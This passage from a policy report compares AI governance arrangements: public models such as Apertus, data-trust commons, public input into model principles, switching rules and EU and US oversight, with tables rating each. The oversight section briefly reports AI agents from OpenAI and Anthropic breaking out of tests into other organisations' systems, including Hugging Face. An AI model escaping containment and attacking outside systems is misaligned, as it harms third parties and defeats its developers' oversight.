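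One reason to spend the money anyway is to insure Switzerland against losing access to foreign AI. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, argues that this access is not guaranteed. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the example of Anthropic, which blocked access to Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. The next Apertus, due in 2027, will be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. That infrastructure still uses American chips, so Switzerland is protected if a foreign developer withdraws its model, but not if chip exports stop.

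### A commons that anyone can pay for

Garrido Merchán proposes giving control of AI to the people whose data it uses. They would join data trusts, each run by an assembly of at most a few hundred members. For wider questions, the assemblies would send delegates with fixed instructions to a federation, and could recall them at any time. Any state or company could contribute money or computers, but it would get no share of the surplus and only one vote, like every other member.

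Garrido Merchán distinguishes two ways a rich contributor might take over. In formal capture, the contributor acquires extra votes or a claim on the profits, which the rules prevent. In structural capture, it gains influence because the others cannot do without what it supplies. Suppose a commons has 1,000 members and one of them, a cloud company, provides 80% of the computing. The company has only 0.1% of the votes, but it could probably win any vote by threatening to switch off its machines. If five suppliers provided 20% each, the commons could survive losing one of them. Garrido Merchán concedes that it may be impossible to find that many interchangeable suppliers of advanced chips, because their manufacture is close to a monopoly.

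Ownership matters even for institutions that already work like a commons. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* uses Ostrom's principles to examine Hugging Face as one of three experiments in decentralised AI governance. Yet Hugging Face is a company, so its owners could agree to sell it to Nvidia without a vote by the people who share their models there, whereas the members of a cooperative could have refused the sale.

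The closest working example of the federation is the Fediverse, a group of social networks, including Mastodon, that run on thousands of independently governed servers. Millions of people use it, but its servers struggle to deal with abuse that crosses between them, and people who switch servers can lose their contacts.

Federations can also fail to reach agreement. If a study of a new disease needs data from ten trusts, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%. Garrido Merchán accepts slower sharing so that personal data stays under its owners' control.

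The most serious weakness of Garrido Merchán's commons is that its federation council could not stop a member, let alone an outsider, from building a model that could cause a catastrophe. The council may coordinate the assemblies but not make laws for them, and any assembly can leave. He acknowledges that the commons can bind only those who join, and that it depends on a state that respects its right to govern itself. Somebody else would therefore have to enforce the safety rules.

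### Asking the public what a model should do

A company can also keep its model and let the public help write the rules the model follows. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles, and a model judges and revises its own answers against them during training. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting list, an approach it called Collective Constitutional AI. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities.

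Consulting the public this way is a cheap way to learn what people want, and a central operator can apply the result to every user at once. It also gives a say to people who could never train a model. But Anthropic chose the question, merged similar proposals, turned them into training instructions, and decided what to do with the finished model. A majority of Americans might also choose rules that don't suit Māori speakers in New Zealand. Participants gain real power only if the company has to adopt their decision or explain publicly why it won't, and if they can check that the model follows it.

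Even then, a list of principles covers only part of what matters. The public might get the fair model it asked for, while the company still decided how fast to develop the next model, whom to sell it to and where to put the data centres.

### Making it easier to leave

Competition rules give users power by making it easier for them to switch suppliers. Some rules forbid data centre owners from charging rival developers more than their own AI divisions. Others require interoperability, so that products from different suppliers can work together, or require suppliers to let customers take their data and settings with them when they leave.

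Suppose a council pays an AI supplier $30,000 a year, and a rival offers the same service for $24,000. If moving the council's records, instructions and software costs $30,000, the switch takes five years to pay for itself. If suppliers had to export everything in a common format, the move might cost $6,000 and pay for itself in one year. The first supplier would then have less room to raise its price.

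The European Union (EU) already has a rule of this kind for the cloud services that many AI models run on. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of these services a right to switch to another provider. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can take the model along when it switches, but one that has paid to adapt a closed model can take its data and has to leave the adapted weights behind.

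Easier switching won't create new suppliers by itself. A customer who can leave one of five data centre owners still has only four others to choose from. Competition authorities can keep the number from shrinking by blocking mergers, but they can't readily make it grow while a leading data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. These rules also don't make models safer. By making rivals stronger, they could even encourage developers to cut safety work short, so the rules need a common safety standard alongside them.

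### Inspectors, auditors and promises

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the oversight schemes compared here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with $30 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $900 million, or about eleven days' sales. A developer that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model might pay the fine, so the power to keep a model off the market is probably the better deterrent.

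The Commission has begun to use these powers, though slowly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies.

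The dispute over these incidents exposes a gap in the law. Some lawyers say that the EU's AI Act covers only models on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. If the courts agree, the Commission can act after an escape, but it would still have little power over a model that a developer kept inside the company and used to build its successor.

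American oversight relies more on the companies' consent. The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline for hiring external auditors would face only embarrassment. A state audit law, such as the one in Illinois, makes outside audits mandatory. Who chooses and pays the auditor still matters, because an audit firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

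Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could fill the gap in the European law because they can watch a model from inside the company during training. An evaluator might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face well before OpenAI did. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and the evaluators have no power to stop anything. They would be much more useful with a legal right to stay and a duty to tell a regulator about serious danger.

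### How the five arrangements compare

The table shows how each arrangement does on the five tests from the start of the report. The entries are judgements, and any arrangement would do worse if it were run badly.

| Arrangement | Protection from catastrophe | Freedom from domination | Fair access to benefits | Fit with local needs | Ability to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models and compute | Little direct effect | Good, if voters and courts can check the government | Good, since anyone can use the model | Good for neglected languages and sensitive data | Users can repair their own copies, but nobody can recall the rest |
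| Commons ownership | Poor, since members can leave | Good, unless one supplier becomes indispensable | Good for members | Very good | Members can change the rules, though slowly |
| Public input into a central model | Depends on the company | Poor, unless the result binds the company | Little effect | Fair, if the people consulted resemble the users | The company can repair every copy, but the public can't make it do so |
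| Competition and interoperability rules | Little direct effect, and may speed up a race | Fair, since customers can leave | Good, through lower prices | Fair, through more choice | Customers can switch, but others stay exposed |
| Binding outside oversight | Best of the five, if inspectors can find and stop a danger | Checks companies but gives the state more power | Little effect | Little effect | Good for the faults that inspectors look for |

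Outside oversight is the only arrangement in the table that offers much protection from catastrophe, but it does little for local needs or fair access. Public models and commons ownership generally do more for local needs and fair access but offer little protection from catastrophe. A country could have all three, because an inspector who tests whether frontier models help people make pathogens has no reason to interfere with a translation service in Ticino.

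### Who watches the safety authority?

A central safety authority could come under the influence of the companies it regulates, or use its powers for unintended purposes. Both risks grow as the authority becomes more important. If it can keep a model off the market, companies can gain or lose fortunes from its decisions, and a government could use it to silence a critic who publishes software the government dislikes.

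At present the EU's authority looks more likely to be too weak. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will rely on the companies for documents, explanations and perhaps recruits. Regulators often come to share an industry's outlook through this kind of reliance. The unit may also face pressure from abroad. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that formal investigations could increase the tension.

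Even so, the authority's remit is growing. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it together, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban addresses a real harm, and European legislators approved it. It is more worrying when an authority stretches its own powers by reinterpreting an old law, as critics may say the Commission did when it claimed authority over models that escape from testing. The courts can decide whether it did, which is a good reason to let companies appeal to them.

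Ostrom's communities used overlapping checks, and a safety authority could too, but such checks have a drawback. Suppose one body misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and a second body is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

| Who can block a model | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two bodies | 4% | 19% |
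| Two bodies, only if they agree | 36% | 1% |

If either of two bodies can block a model, a company that captures one still has to get a dangerous model past the other, but it could use the captured body to block its rivals' safe models. If both bodies must agree to block a model, the captured body can't block rivals by itself, but it can protect the company by refusing to agree. A compromise would let either body pause a release for 60 days while a court or a third body decided. A captured body could then delay a rival's model but not ban it, and a dangerous model would get through only if both bodies failed to pause it or the final decision was wrong.

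The law could also list the few capabilities that the authority may test for, and make its strongest powers expire unless legislators renew them, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend for emergency uses of AI. But expiry dates also give companies a regular chance to lobby for weaker rules. The EU uses a milder safeguard in the forum that advises on the AI Act. In November 2026 the forum's members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent the rest, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The forum can complain if the AI Office starts to favour one side, but it cannot overrule the office.

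### Are public projects too small to matter?

The other serious objection is that public and cooperative projects can't restrain companies hundreds of times their size. The objection would be right if they had to do it by building better models. Schlag says in EPFL's announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Chalmers thinks no number of local institutions can undo the concentration of frontier development, although they can force developers to satisfy many demanding customers at once.

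A licensing body or a hospital can refuse a supplier's terms much more easily when it has another model to use, even a weaker one, provided that model is good enough for the job. Apertus seems good enough to translate residence permits, but it would be no substitute for a frontier model in defending a hospital's network against the newest hacking tools.

Public projects also train people. Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" for what a country loses by never building models, because the skill comes from practice and gets harder to acquire the longer a country waits. An authority with 36 evaluators would benefit from engineers who had trained a large model without working for the companies they would inspect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them would be difficult because those companies can pay far more.

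Governments could build something larger together. A data centre like Colossus 2 would cost about $58 billion, or roughly $130 for each of the EU's 450 million residents, not counting staff, electricity or replacing outdated chips. Such a project could compete near the frontier. It would also be one of the world's most powerful AI developers, owned by governments, so it would need outside inspectors at least as much as OpenAI or Anthropic does.
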